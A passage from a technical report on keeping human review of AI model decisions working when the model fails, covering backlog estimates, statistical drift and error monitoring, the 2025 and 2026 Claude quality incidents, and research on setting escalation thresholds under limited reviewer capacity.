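If a surge also raises the escalated share to 20% for three hours while reviews take twice as long, the backlog reaches 510 cases instead of 420. It keeps growing after escalations return to normal, and starts to shrink only once reviewers have their usual information back. Managers who calculated recovery time from the normal 12 minutes per review would wrongly expect the queue to clear in two days.

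In a full outage, most of the cases that reach reviewers are routine, which complicates the estimate. Suppose that without the model, the doubtful 5% take 24 minutes each and the routine cases take 6. The average is then about 7 minutes, and the team could finish around 104 cases an hour, which is more than the ordinary 60 but far short of 1,000. An organisation should therefore time both kinds of case without the model, ideally during practice sessions, and weight the times by the mix it expects in each type of failure.

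### What reviewers need to see instead

The most useful substitute for a model's suggestion is the material the model worked from. For an insurance claim, that means the claim form, scanned invoices, policy terms and any letters from the claimant. For a post, it means the full text and images, the conversation around it and the rule it may have broken. A reviewer who normally reads the model's transcript of an invoice needs the original scan, because a transcript or translation made by the failing model isn't raw evidence.

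Reviewers also need access to these files when the model is unavailable. If they can open a claim only through a page that waits for the model's summary, an outage stops their work too. Storing the originals separately, with a plain view that loads without any AI output, avoids this and takes little extra work.

van de Sande and colleagues recommend interfaces that expose uncertainty and show the visual basis of a cue. In a review queue this could be a link from each extracted amount to the place on the invoice where the model found it, which would let reviewers catch a misread figure in seconds. It wouldn't reveal a second invoice that the model had overlooked, so irreversible decisions still call for a look through the whole file.

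The display should also show whether the model found nothing suspicious or didn't run. A blank space where warnings usually appear can look like a clean result, and a default of "approve" or a score from before the fault is worse. If a plain notice says the model's output is unavailable, reviewers know to do the search themselves. When scores are available but unreliable, replacing them with the same notice is safer than showing them with a warning, because reviewers may keep using a number they can see.

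## Detecting that the model has degraded

Somebody has to notice that a model's scores are unreliable before the service can hide them from reviewers. An outage is obvious within minutes because requests fail, but a model that gives wrong scores with high confidence may go undetected for weeks, until customers complain. Several other signals appear between those extremes, and each misses some kinds of failure.

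### Failed requests and slow answers

The service can automatically count failed requests and time every answer. Suppose it handles about 80 requests every five minutes, and one or two normally fail each hour. If a quarter of requests start failing, about 20 will fail in the first five minutes. Slower answers can give an even earlier warning if a provider is running short of capacity.

These measures catch outages but not wrong answers, which usually arrive as promptly as right ones.

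### Shifts in inputs and scores

Within about an hour, the service has enough cases to compare the inputs (such as the type of document or the amount claimed) and the model's risk scores with those from a normal period. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) adds the frequency of each answer, such as the share of claims the model approves. None of these comparisons requires knowing the right answers.

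A common measure in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI). It sorts cases into bins and compares the share in each bin now, P, with the share in the reference period, q:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_j (P_j-q_j)\ln\frac{P_j}{q_j}$$

According to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), the usual rule of thumb is that a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 indicates no substantial change and a PSI of 0.25 or more indicates a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026) puts the upper cut-off at 0.2. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, objects that such cut-offs lack a theoretical basis and known error rates.

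They are also poorly suited to a review queue. Suppose the invented service uses two bins, for scores above and below the escalation threshold. If the escalated share doubles from 5% to 10%, the PSI is only 0.04, even though the queue now receives 100 cases an hour and reviewers can finish 60. If the share rises from 5% to 20%, the PSI is 0.23, which counts as significant under one rule and small under the other.

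More bins make the PSI more sensitive but also more prone to false alarms. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that one small bin can dominate the total, and proposes a standard error that would turn the PSI into a statistical test. If a category appears in only one of the two periods, the PSI is infinite, so a single claim on a new form could trigger an alarm.

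The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares scores from two periods without sorting them into bins. It calculates the share of cases at or below each possible score in each period, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. With n cases in one period and m in the other, a gap larger than about 1.36√((n+m)/nm) would arise by chance 5% of the time. For two hours of 1,000 cases each, the gap has to exceed 0.061, so the test could miss a doubling of escalations from 5% to 10%. For two days of 24,000 cases each, a gap of 0.012 is enough, so changes too small to matter will trigger an alarm. A service that runs the test every hour should expect about one false alarm a day.

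The difficulty with both measures is that inputs can shift without the model making more errors. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) gives an example in which a model predicts income from census survey data. The average inputs in Washington, DC and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the model's error rate was 17.1% in California, 14.9% in DC and 27.8% in South Dakota. Similarly, a storm could shift an insurer's inputs but lower its model's error rate by bringing in thousands of simple claims for broken windows.

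Errors can also rise without any shift in inputs. If the insurer changes its policy terms, the same claims keep arriving but some of the right answers change, which is called concept drift. Solozobov tested whether label-free measures could detect drift by adding artificial changes to about 590,000 transactions from a fraud dataset. A combination of these measures detected every change that altered the inputs, but missed the changes that altered only which transactions were fraudulent. Fraudsters have a reason to cause the second kind of change, since they try to make their transactions look ordinary.

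### The escalation rate and reviewers' overrides

The escalation rate directly measures how much work is reaching people. In the invented service it is 50 cases an hour and varies randomly by about seven either way. A jump to 200 is clear within 15 minutes, but a rise to 60, which would use all of the reviewers' capacity, takes four or five hours to distinguish from random variation.

A fall in escalations should trigger an alarm too. If the model becomes overconfident and the queue drops from 50 cases an hour to 20, a busy team may welcome the lighter load even though doubtful cases are now passing without review. An alarm on the escalation rate won't detect a rise in errors if the model's confidence scores don't change.

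The override rate, which is the share of escalated answers that reviewers change, helps identify why escalations have jumped. Suppose the rate is normally 35%. If a scoring fault sends reviewers 150 extra cases an hour that the model mostly got right, the rate falls to about 10%. If a news event has made the cases harder, it stays near 35% or rises. The first 60 reviews would include about six overrides with the scoring fault and at least 21 or so with the news event, so an hour of reviewing is enough to distinguish the two causes.

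Reviewers can detect degradation promptly only if they look at recent cases. A team with a seven-hour backlog that works in order of arrival is assessing the model as it was seven hours ago. Reviewing a few of the newest cases first avoids this delay.

Override rates are hard to interpret on their own. According to *Why do users override alerts?*, clinicians don't accept or act on about 90% of the alerts from hospital software, so even a very high rate may be normal. For one malfunctioning alert, *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* notes that the override rate depended on the number of patients and how ill they were. Overrides also can't reveal errors in cases that never reach a reviewer.

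### Why some unescalated cases need checking

Statisticians call this last problem selective labels. A label is the right answer to a case, and the problem arises when an earlier decision determines which cases get one. For example, a bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the idea in machine learning to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, and a closely related problem in medicine, verification bias, to 1983. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists content moderation among the fields where selective labels occur.

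In the hypothetical service, the risk score determines which cases are labeled, and the 950 cases that the model decides on its own each hour are never labeled.

Researchers often correct for selective labels by giving more weight to the kinds of case that are rarely labelled. This assumes that every kind of case has some chance of being labelled, which *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues is often unreasonable. The assumption fails here because cases below the escalation threshold are never labelled, so more data from the queue won't help.

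Random auditing gives each of those cases a known chance of being reviewed. If reviewers check five of the 950 each hour, that chance is about 0.5%, and the sample's error rate is an unbiased estimate of the model's, provided the reviewers judge correctly. A service can audit large claims more often if it gives each of them less weight when calculating the overall error rate.

### How quickly an audit detects a rise in errors

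Five audits an hour come to 120 a day. At a 2% error rate, reviewers would find two or three errors a day, and about seven at 6%. Some normal days will have five errors, so a manager who looks at daily totals will either wait too long or raise false alarms.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart makes better use of the same audits by adding up the evidence case by case. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a version for yes-or-no outcomes that tests for a rise in a hospital's failure rate. For a rise from 2% to 6%, the chart starts at zero and changes after each audit:

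$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+w_t)$$

$$w_t=\begin{cases}\ln(0.06/0.02)\approx 1.10 & \text{if the answer is wrong}\\[2pt] \ln(0.94/0.98)\approx -0.042 & \text{if the answer is right}\end{cases}$$

Each weight is the logarithm of how much more likely that result is at a 6% error rate than at 2%. One error raises the chart's total as much as 26 correct answers lower it. The total never falls below zero, so a long good record can't hide a new problem. With an alarm level of 4, a chart starting at zero triggers the alarm if there are four errors within 13 audits or five within 40.

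At a 6% error rate, the chart rises by an average of 0.06 × 1.10 − 0.94 × 0.042, or about 0.027, per audit. At that pace, it would take about 150 audits to reach 4. The actual average is lower because the chart cannot fall below zero during a run of right answers. A standard approximation that allows for this floor gives 113 audits, but it ignores that the last error usually carries the chart some way past 4. Following the chart step by step gives an average of about 130 audits, or 26 hours at five audits an hour. The approximations range from 22 to 30 hours. After 26 hours, at 38 extra errors an hour, the model has made almost 1,000 more wrong decisions than it would have at a 2% error rate.

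A more severe failure is faster to detect. If the error rate jumped to 20%, the same chart would detect the change after about 23 audits, or less than five hours.

The chart also gives false alarms. If the error rate stays at 2%, the chart still reaches its alarm level of 4 about once every 4,000 audits, or every 800 hours (nearly five weeks). Lowering the alarm level to 3 cuts the average detection time to 18 hours but brings a false alarm every 11 days. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) explains that designers usually choose an acceptable false-alarm interval first, then make detection as fast as that interval allows.

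These figures depend heavily on an accurate estimate of the normal error rate. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) warns that errors in estimating this baseline greatly affect how control charts perform. If 500 past audits contained ten errors, the estimate is 2%, but the true rate could easily be 3%. At 3%, the chart would raise a false alarm about once a week, and staff would probably learn to ignore it.

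If auditors catch only half of the errors, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 6% looks like a rise from 1% to 3%. Detecting it then takes about twice as long as it would if auditors caught every error, even with a chart designed for the lower rates.

### The cost of faster detection

Doubling the number of audits halves the detection time, but audits take reviewers' time too. If each takes 12 minutes and the twelve reviewers do them alongside their 50 escalated cases an hour, the effects are:

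| Audits an hour | Average detection time | Extra wrong decisions by then | Mean wait in an ordinary hour | Recovery from the three-hour surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No detection by audit | No limit | 2.7 minutes | 42 hours |
| 5 | 26 hours | 990 | 8.3 minutes | 87 hours |
| 9 | 14 hours | 550 | 56 minutes | 447 hours |

At nine audits an hour, the team has spare capacity for only one more case an hour. It would detect the fault sooner but need almost three weeks to recover from a three-hour surge.

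Adding a thirteenth reviewer is better than suspending audits during a surge, because five audits an hour are one reviewer's workload. Suspending audits would bring recovery back to 42 hours, but the team would then have no check on the model's unescalated decisions for almost two days, just when there is reason to suspect the model.

Another option is to audit lightly until something looks wrong. Cao's method starts a burst of audits when the inputs shift, and raises an alarm only if the audits find too many errors. If all twelve reviewers switched to auditing, they would finish 130 cases in just over two hours. In that time, about 108 escalated cases would build up, which would take another 11 hours to clear.

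After a harmless shift, the team would spend those 11 hours without benefit. In Cao's experiments, the method requested almost every label after such a shift. The method also needs a second trigger, based on the audits, for errors that rise without any change in inputs. Cao proves that this kind of trigger cannot react before the next audit. In the invented service, that wait is at most 12 minutes, so most of the possible gain comes from the extra audits.

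### Monitoring with few labels or none

Few researchers have studied how to monitor a model without knowing the right answers (labels). *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, lists 45 sources on detecting a fall in performance, but only six on monitoring without labels and two on monitoring with limited labels.

The simplest label-free method estimates accuracy from the model's own confidence. If the model gives its answers an average probability of 97%, the estimated accuracy is 97%. Solozobov points out that this works only while the model is well calibrated. Concept drift damages calibration and typically makes the method overestimate accuracy, so the method is least reliable when drift has degraded the model.

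*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that trains the last layer of a model to produce a range of plausible predictions for each case. D3M first measures how far those predictions disagree with the model's main answer on normal data. Once the model is in use, D3M raises an alarm if the disagreement on a new batch is unusually high.

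D3M detected the model's decline 99% of the time using batches of 50 tissue images from unfamiliar hospitals. For heart disease records the figure was 69% and varied widely between runs. D3M also gave few false alarms on later hospital records that differed from a model's training data but barely affected its accuracy. That is an advantage over the PSI, which can't distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones.

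D3M's guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data has changed. D3M also requires access to the model's internals, so a service can't use it on a model available only through a provider's API. The service could instead compare the model's answers with a second model's, but it would miss mistakes that both models make.

Even a few human labels seem to be worth collecting. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines them with a larger number of labels produced by another model. The method estimates the deployed model's error rate from the model-made labels, then corrects the estimate by measuring how wrong those labels are on the cases that people also labelled. The corrected estimate is unbiased even if the labelling model is poor, though a better one leads to faster alarms.

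In their experiments, each step had one human label and 15 model-made ones. The table shows how many steps passed between the error rate crossing the limit and the alarm:

| Task | Both kinds of label | Human labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 160 | 200 |
| Language model answering questions | 220 | 250 |

A method that used no human labels raised no alarm in the image experiment. If the hypothetical service saved the same 12% to 20% of its 130 audits, it would detect the fault three to five hours sooner with no extra reviewer time. This estimate is rough because the audit-saving method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. Unlike a CUSUM chart, it would be slower to detect a fault after a long period of good performance.

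### Complaints

Complaints are usually the last sign that a model has degraded. They can reveal errors that every automatic check missed, but only those that somebody notices and has a reason to report. Claimants often contest a wrong refusal, but few report a payment they should not have received.

The delay depends on the type of work. Solozobov notes that card fraud is typically discovered after days or weeks, when customers report charges they didn't make, and that outcomes in insurance can take months or years. Suppose one wrong decision in 20 leads to a complaint, which arrives a week later. If the error rate rises from 2% to 6%, complaints will rise from about one an hour to about three, but only after a week, when the model has already made about 6,400 extra wrong decisions.

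### The decline in Claude's answers in 2025

Complaints led Anthropic to three faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One was the routing fault described earlier. Another corrupted some of Claude's output, and the third sometimes made the software drop the most likely next word.

| Fault | Models affected | Began | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September, with the rollout finished by 18 September |
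| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
| Faulty choice of words | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users during the fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a much larger share of their messages misrouted. Anthropic gave no shares for the other two faults.

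Users began complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It started investigating in late August, as the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Its regular checks included benchmarks, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. The benchmarks missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

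An audit sample would also have been slow to detect the fault at first. Even if every misrouted request had produced a wrong answer, misrouting 0.8% of requests would have raised the invented service's error rate only from 2% to 2.8%, and the CUSUM chart would have taken about nine days to reach its alarm level. At the 16% peak, if a quarter of the misrouted requests had gone wrong as a result, the error rate would have risen by four percentage points, as in the worked example. The chart takes about 26 hours to detect a rise of that size, but the peak was brief.

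Some of the corruption would have been easier to catch, because Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, which a simple check can detect. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters before it releases changes. It also promised to develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

An organisation that rents a model can check for degradation each day by rerunning a fixed set of past cases with known answers. This takes no reviewer time, but the cases have to go through the same route as live traffic, and they won't reveal errors on new kinds of case.

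In early 2026 users complained again, this time about Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problems to three changes made between 4 March and 16 April. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, and told the model to keep its answers short. Anthropic's evaluations and internal use didn't reproduce the problems at first.

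The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers found a 3% drop on one evaluation only after they ran a broader set and removed lines from the prompt one at a time. An organisation that edits its own prompts could cause a similar decline even when nothing is wrong at the provider.

None of the three changes affected the API, so a review team that used the API and treated the public complaints as an alarm would have looked for a fault that didn't affect it.

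## Setting the escalation threshold when review capacity is limited

A service that knows how far it can trust its model must still decide which cases to send to its twelve reviewers. The usual method is a fixed escalation threshold, such as a risk score of 0.3. Several researchers have proposed moving the threshold as the backlog or the model's reliability changes. The case for doing so is strong when demand or staffing changes suddenly, and weaker when both are steady.

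### Why a fixed threshold fails

With a fixed threshold of 0.3, a case that scores 0.31 joins the queue whether two cases are waiting or 420. Permanently raising the threshold would reduce the queue in a surge but leave review capacity unused on ordinary days. Suppose reviewers can check 60 cases an hour, and a surge raises the number scoring above 0.3 from 50 an hour to 200, with the same mix of scores. To stay within capacity, the service would need a threshold that escalates only the riskiest 30% of these cases. On an ordinary day, that threshold would escalate 15 cases an hour and leave the model to decide the other 35 doubtful cases alone. If a third of those decisions are wrong, the service makes about 12 errors an hour in cases that its reviewers had time to check.

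Lykouris and Weng prove that a fixed threshold can be as bad as having no reviewers, because on some days every post may be of a kind that the threshold leaves unreviewed. Escalating every post can also fail. In their example, one post arrives in each period and reviewers need two periods on average to finish one. An ideal policy would review half of the posts immediately. The platform's loss is twice as high with no review as under the ideal policy. If the platform escalates every post, its loss is still at least a third higher than under the ideal policy, because the queue grows until posts do most of their harm while they wait.

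### What one more escalation costs

"Learning to defer" methods train a system to hand some decisions to people. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev object that these methods usually treat the cost of asking a person as constant. A constant cost is reasonable if the organisation pays outside workers by the task, but a fixed team can finish only so many cases an hour, so each case it accepts delays the cases behind it.

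Their rule is to escalate a case with risk score s when

$$c(s)\ge c_h+\Delta$$

where c(s) is the expected cost of letting the model decide, c_h is the cost of the review itself and Δ is the cost of the extra delay.

Suppose a wrong decision in the invented service costs £50, a review costs £15, and each hour that a case waits costs 50p. The scores are well calibrated, so a case that scores 0.3 has a 30% chance of being wrong and an expected error cost of £15. On an ordinary day, one more escalation adds about half an hour of waiting across all cases, which costs 25p. The service should therefore escalate cases with an expected error cost of at least £15.25, a threshold of about 0.3.

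At the end of the three-hour surge, with 420 cases waiting, the same escalation costs much more. The escalated case waits seven hours and delays each of the 2,100 cases that arrive during the recovery by about a minute, adding another 35 hours. These 42 hours of delay cost £21, so the expected error cost must now reach £36 to justify escalation, and the threshold rises to 0.72. On these figures, the threshold rises by 0.1 for every 100 cases waiting.

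That is too steep, because a higher threshold also reduces later escalations. If it cut them from 50 an hour to 30, the backlog would clear in 14 hours instead of 42. The extra delay would then cost £7, and the right threshold would be 0.44. The best current threshold therefore depends on later thresholds, so a proper solution has to find them together.

Wang and Rachev do this with dynamic programming, a method that works out the best decision in every possible situation by accounting for the costs that follow. If V(q, θ) is the lowest expected future cost with q cases in the queue and the model in reliability state θ, the delay cost is

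$$\Delta(q,\theta)=V(q+1,\theta)-V(q,\theta)$$

They show that Δ never falls as the queue grows, so a longer backlog never lowers the threshold. The service can calculate the thresholds in advance and store them in a table, so the software only has to look up the current one when a case arrives.

The rule assumes that reviewers are always right. If they get 10% of cases wrong, each review is less useful, and the ordinary threshold in the example rises from about 0.3 to 0.4. Wang and Rachev also leave out reviewer fatigue, which could make extra escalations even less worthwhile.

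### When the model becomes less reliable

A less reliable model makes more errors at the same score, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But if the fault is likely to last, many more doubtful cases will soon need the same reviewers. That makes delay more harmful and favors a higher threshold.

Suppose a faulty update means that a score of 0.3 now corresponds to a 50% chance of error, and other scores understate the risk in the same proportion. Escalations jump to 200 an hour, as in the earlier surge. The expected error cost of a case that scores 0.3 rises from £15 to £25. Whether the threshold should fall depends on how long the fault lasts:

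| Expected length of fault | Extra waiting from one escalation at the start | Delay cost | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1.25 hours | 63p | 0.19 |
| 3 hours | 45 hours | £22.50 | 0.45 |

In the short fault, the queue soon clears and the service can afford to check more cases. In the long one, reviewers should concentrate on the worst cases, even though the model has become less reliable at every score. (As before, 0.45 is somewhat too high, because raising the threshold would itself shorten the queue.)

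The threshold therefore falls only if the error cost of a case at the current threshold rises by more than the delay cost. Wang and Rachev prove that it falls under a stricter condition, which compares the smallest increase in error cost at any score with the largest increase in delay cost at any queue length:

$$\min_s\bigl[c(s,\text{degraded})-c(s,\text{normal})\bigr]\ge\max_q\bigl[\Delta(q,\text{degraded})-\Delta(q,\text{normal})\bigr]$$

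They call this condition typical of high-stakes work such as fraud detection and healthcare, where missing a problem is far worse than a delay. But it is very hard to meet. In their example, a case that scores zero has no error cost in either state, so the left side of the condition is zero. Their proof then applies only if degradation never raises the delay cost, however long the queue. When the condition doesn't hold, the threshold can still fall, as it did in their simulation, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

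One proposal is for managers to switch automatically to much lower thresholds when a drift alarm goes off, and to staff for the extra work. This could work well for a brief fault or a team with people in reserve, but it would make the queue worse for twelve reviewers facing a three-hour fault. The suggested alarms, the population stability index and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, also react to harmless shifts in the inputs, so they could flood the queue when the model is working normally.

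### Thresholds in Wang and Rachev's example

The example is a content moderation service that receives 10 cases a minute. A review costs 2. Letting the model decide a case costs 50s² when the model is working normally and 100s² when it has degraded. At a delay cost of 10, the normal threshold solves 50s² = 12, which gives 0.49. The risk scores follow a beta distribution with a mean of 0.29, so most are fairly low. Together these assumptions give the number of cases that go to review:

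| Delay cost | Threshold, normal | Cases a minute | Threshold, degraded | Cases a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 6.6 | 0.14 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 1.2 | 0.35 | 3.3 |

Wang and Rachev give the capacity of their five reviewers as 7.5 cases a minute, but each reviewer finishes 1.2 a minute, so the correct figure is 6. At that capacity, with no penalty for delay, the queue would grow even while the model was working normally. A delay penalty of about 3 would be enough to reduce escalations to 6 a minute during degradation.

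In the example, the condition on reliability can also fail easily when the queue is short. If the delay cost is zero before the fault, the threshold falls only if the fault raises that cost to less than 2. If the delay cost starts at 10, the threshold falls unless the fault raises it above 22.

### What their simulation shows

Wang and Rachev simulated 10,000 minutes of this service under three policies. One used a fixed threshold, one adjusted the threshold to the queue, and one adjusted it to both the queue and the model's reliability:

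| Policy | Average cost | Average queue | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Watches the queue | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Watches the queue and reliability | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

About 97% of the saving comes from watching the queue. Also watching reliability cuts the cost by only another 3.5% but reduces severe errors by almost half. An organisation that cares a lot about those errors should give them a higher cost in the formula, which would lower the thresholds.

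The text of the paper attributes "massive queues" to the fixed policy, but the table shows that this policy had by far the shortest queue, with an average of 0.22 cases, including those under review. At 50 seconds a review, that means reviewers received about one case every four minutes and were busy only 4% of the time. The fixed policy did badly because it sent them so few cases.

A different fixed threshold would probably have done much better. On the paper's stated figures, a threshold of 0.3 would send 4.2 cases a minute to review. The total cost per minute would be about 23 (12.5 for errors, 8.4 for reviews and 2.2 for delay), which is lower than any cost in the table, including that of the supposedly optimal policy. This comparison assumes that the table gives costs per minute, which seems likely because letting the model decide everything would cost about 64 a minute, not far above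 the fixed policy's 58.37. Either the search for the best fixed threshold went wrong, or the simulation used different settings from those in the paper.

The simulation is therefore poor evidence that a moving threshold halves costs. It also tested the threshold under mild conditions. Cases arrived at a steady average rate, the number of reviewers never changed, and each period of degradation lasted only five minutes on average. The faults in Claude lasted for days or weeks, long enough for a very large backlog to form. Degradation was also detected immediately in the simulation, whereas the audit in the invented service takes about 26 hours to detect a rise in errors from 2% to 6%.

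### The capacity boundary

A threshold can always rise far enough to empty the queue, but the model then decides cases that are too risky to leave to it. Wang and Rachev propose an upper limit for each reliability state: the highest threshold at which the expected cost of the model's errors stays within a set tolerance. Every case above that limit must go to a person. If π_θ is the share of time the model spends in state θ and λ_θ is the number of these mandatory reviews per hour in that state, the average mandatory workload is

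$$\Lambda=\sum_\theta \pi_\theta\lambda_\theta$$

If Λ is below review capacity, some policy can stay within the limits and keep the average backlog finite. If Λ is above capacity, no choice of thresholds can do both, so the organisation has to hire more reviewers or accept fewer cases.

The paper's error in capacity makes the review load look manageable when it is close to the limit. If the tolerance in its example were an average error cost of 0.5 per case, the upper limits would be 0.23 in normal operation and 0.19 during degradation, and about 5.7 and 6.8 cases a minute would need review, respectively. With the model degraded a fifth of the time, the average would be 5.9 cases a minute, which is 79% of the paper's stated capacity of 7.5 but 99% of the true capacity of 6.

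A service below the boundary can also build up a large backlog during one long surge. Suppose that in the invented service the mandatory workload is 50 cases an hour normally and 200 when the model has degraded. If the model is degraded 5% of the time, the average is 57.5, just under the capacity of 60. If each fault lasts an hour and they are evenly spread out, each leaves a backlog of 140, which clears in 14 hours, before the next fault begins. But a single 18-day fault, which also takes up 5% of a year, would leave more than 60,000 cases waiting, and the team would need over eight months to clear them. The boundary can show that a team is too small for its average workload, but the service still needs to calculate the backlog hour by hour for its longest plausible fault.

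### BACID, a rule that limits each queue

Lykouris and Weng designed a simpler rule for content moderation, called BACID. It doesn't need a forecast of how many posts will arrive or how many reviewers will be on duty. The platform sorts posts into types, such as text or video, and sends a new post to review if

$$\beta r\ell\ge Q$$

Here r is the expected harm in each period if the platform decides without review, from leaving up a harmful post or removing a harmless one. The post's lifetime, ℓ, is the number of periods in which people would see it, and Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The constant β sets how much queueing the platform will accept. As in the invented service, the threshold for review rises in proportion to the backlog.

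The rule limits the queue because the platform stops adding posts of a type once Q exceeds βrℓ. When a reviewer is free, the platform chooses the type with the highest product of queue length and review speed and gives the reviewer its oldest post. The model has already made a provisional decision on each post, and the reviewer can reverse it.

In a simulation of 500,000 periods, the number of reviewers repeatedly dropped from nine to two, where it stayed for a fifth of the time in total. One type of post was usually harmless, and the other was harmful about half the time. If posts last 500 periods, BACID's formula allows at most two of the usually harmless posts and six of the borderline ones to wait at once. Nine reviewers could clear a full queue in about 18 periods and two could clear it in about 80, so reviews would still come early in a post's life.

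Lykouris and Weng compared BACID with five policies that did not account for the backlog. BACID's average loss stayed close to that of an ideal benchmark at every lifetime they tried, from 50 to 500 periods. The other policies had much higher losses, which generally grew in proportion to the lifetime. One of them used the actual arrival rates and number of reviewers in every period to set how many posts it escalated. This is better evidence for watching the queue than Wang and Rachev's simulation, because staffing changed sharply and even a policy with perfect information about staffing did worse than BACID.

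However, BACID assumes that the platform knows how harmful each type of post tends to be. When Lykouris and Weng removed that assumption, a simple version of the rule that learned from reviewers' labels failed. They simulated two types of post, one with a 50% chance of being harmful and the other with a 95% chance but a shorter lifetime. The queue for the first type was always longer, so reviewers never saw the second. The platform therefore had no labels for the second type and left those posts up. About 38,000 of them arrived during the simulation.

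Their remedy is a separate queue for posts whose type the platform still knows too little about. The queue holds only one post at a time, and reviewers take that post first. This fixed the failure and used little review capacity. The queue serves much the same purpose as an audit sample, but the extra reviews stop once the platform is confident about a type. The method also assumes that each type's harmfulness never changes, so a service that expects its model to degrade would have to keep sampling.

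### KL-PBD, a rule that learns how far to trust the model

An organisation that has just started using a language model may not know how accurate the model is at each confidence level. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm, KL-PBD, that learns this from reviewers' verdicts. Much like Wang and Rachev's rule, it compares the expected cost of a wrong answer with the cost of review and delay. It escalates more readily when it has little evidence about the model.

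For each confidence level, KL-PBD calculates a cautious estimate of accuracy. If reviewers have checked N answers at that level and found a share ĥ of them right, the estimate is the lowest accuracy q, no higher than ĥ, that satisfies

$$N\left[\hat h\ln\frac{\hat h}{q}+(1-\hat h)\ln\frac{1-\hat h}{1-q}\right]\le\ln T+\ln\ln T$$

where T is the total number of cases the system expects to handle. The expression in brackets grows as q moves further from what reviewers have found, so more reviews allow only a smaller gap between q and ĥ. With no reviews, the estimate is zero. With the costs and review speed used in the main experiments and T at 100,000, 39 correct answers in a row would raise it to about 0.70. That is high enough for KL-PBD to accept the model's answers at that confidence level even when the queue is empty.

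The experiments used Qwen language models and large sets of mathematics and medical questions. A model answered each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed served as its confidence score. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. Reviewers finished a question in 35% of rounds, and the queue held at most eight questions.

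The table gives the extra loss over 100,000 questions, compared with the best policy for someone who already knows the model's accuracy at each level. An extra loss of 100 is as bad as 100 more wrong answers.

| Rule | School mathematics, smaller model | Medical questions, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 288 | 100 |
| KL-PBD+, a less cautious version | 94 | 40 |
| Uses the plain average of past verdicts | 1,468 | 2,237 |
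| Takes the confidence score at face value | 146 | 2,579 |
| Learns accuracy but ignores the queue | 4,655 | 7,611 |

On the mathematics questions, the smaller model's scores were close to its actual accuracy, so using them without correction worked better than standard KL-PBD. On the medical questions, the scores were nearly useless. Even when all 20 of the larger model's answers agreed, they were right only 79% of the time. A service may gain little from the algorithm if it has already checked its scores against past cases, but it could lose a great deal by trusting unchecked scores.

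Answers with higher confidence scores can also be less accurate. For some of the question sets, answers at one confidence level were right less often than others with lower confidence, so the best policy escalated the more confident answers and accepted the less confident ones. No single threshold on the raw score can do this.

Plain averages fail because of the selective labels problem. A few lucky answers early on can make answers at one confidence level look more reliable than they are. The system then stops escalating those answers, so it gets no more verdicts that could correct the mistake. With one small model and one set of mathematics questions, this made the extra cost vary from 11 to 10,658 between runs.

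Saketos and colleagues also varied the reviewers' speed on the medical questions, over 50,000 rounds. When reviewers finished a question in only a fifth of rounds, the extra cost was 66 for KL-PBD and 10,060 for the rule that ignored the queue. When they finished one in every round, they could always keep up, and the extra costs were 113 and 158, so taking the queue into account brought almost no benefit.

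These results may not hold when a model degrades, because the experiments kept the accuracy at each confidence level constant. Suppose reviewers have found 900 of 1,000 answers right at one level, and accuracy then falls to 50%. After another 250 reviews, the average is still 82%. If the service already accepts every answer at that level without review, it receives no new verdicts and the estimate doesn't change. The service would need an audit sample to detect the fall, and it should discard verdicts from before the fault. But KL-PBD would then start again from zero and escalate heavily while the reviewers were already busy. The experiments also assumed that reviewers are always right.

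### DeCCaF, which fixes each reviewer's workload

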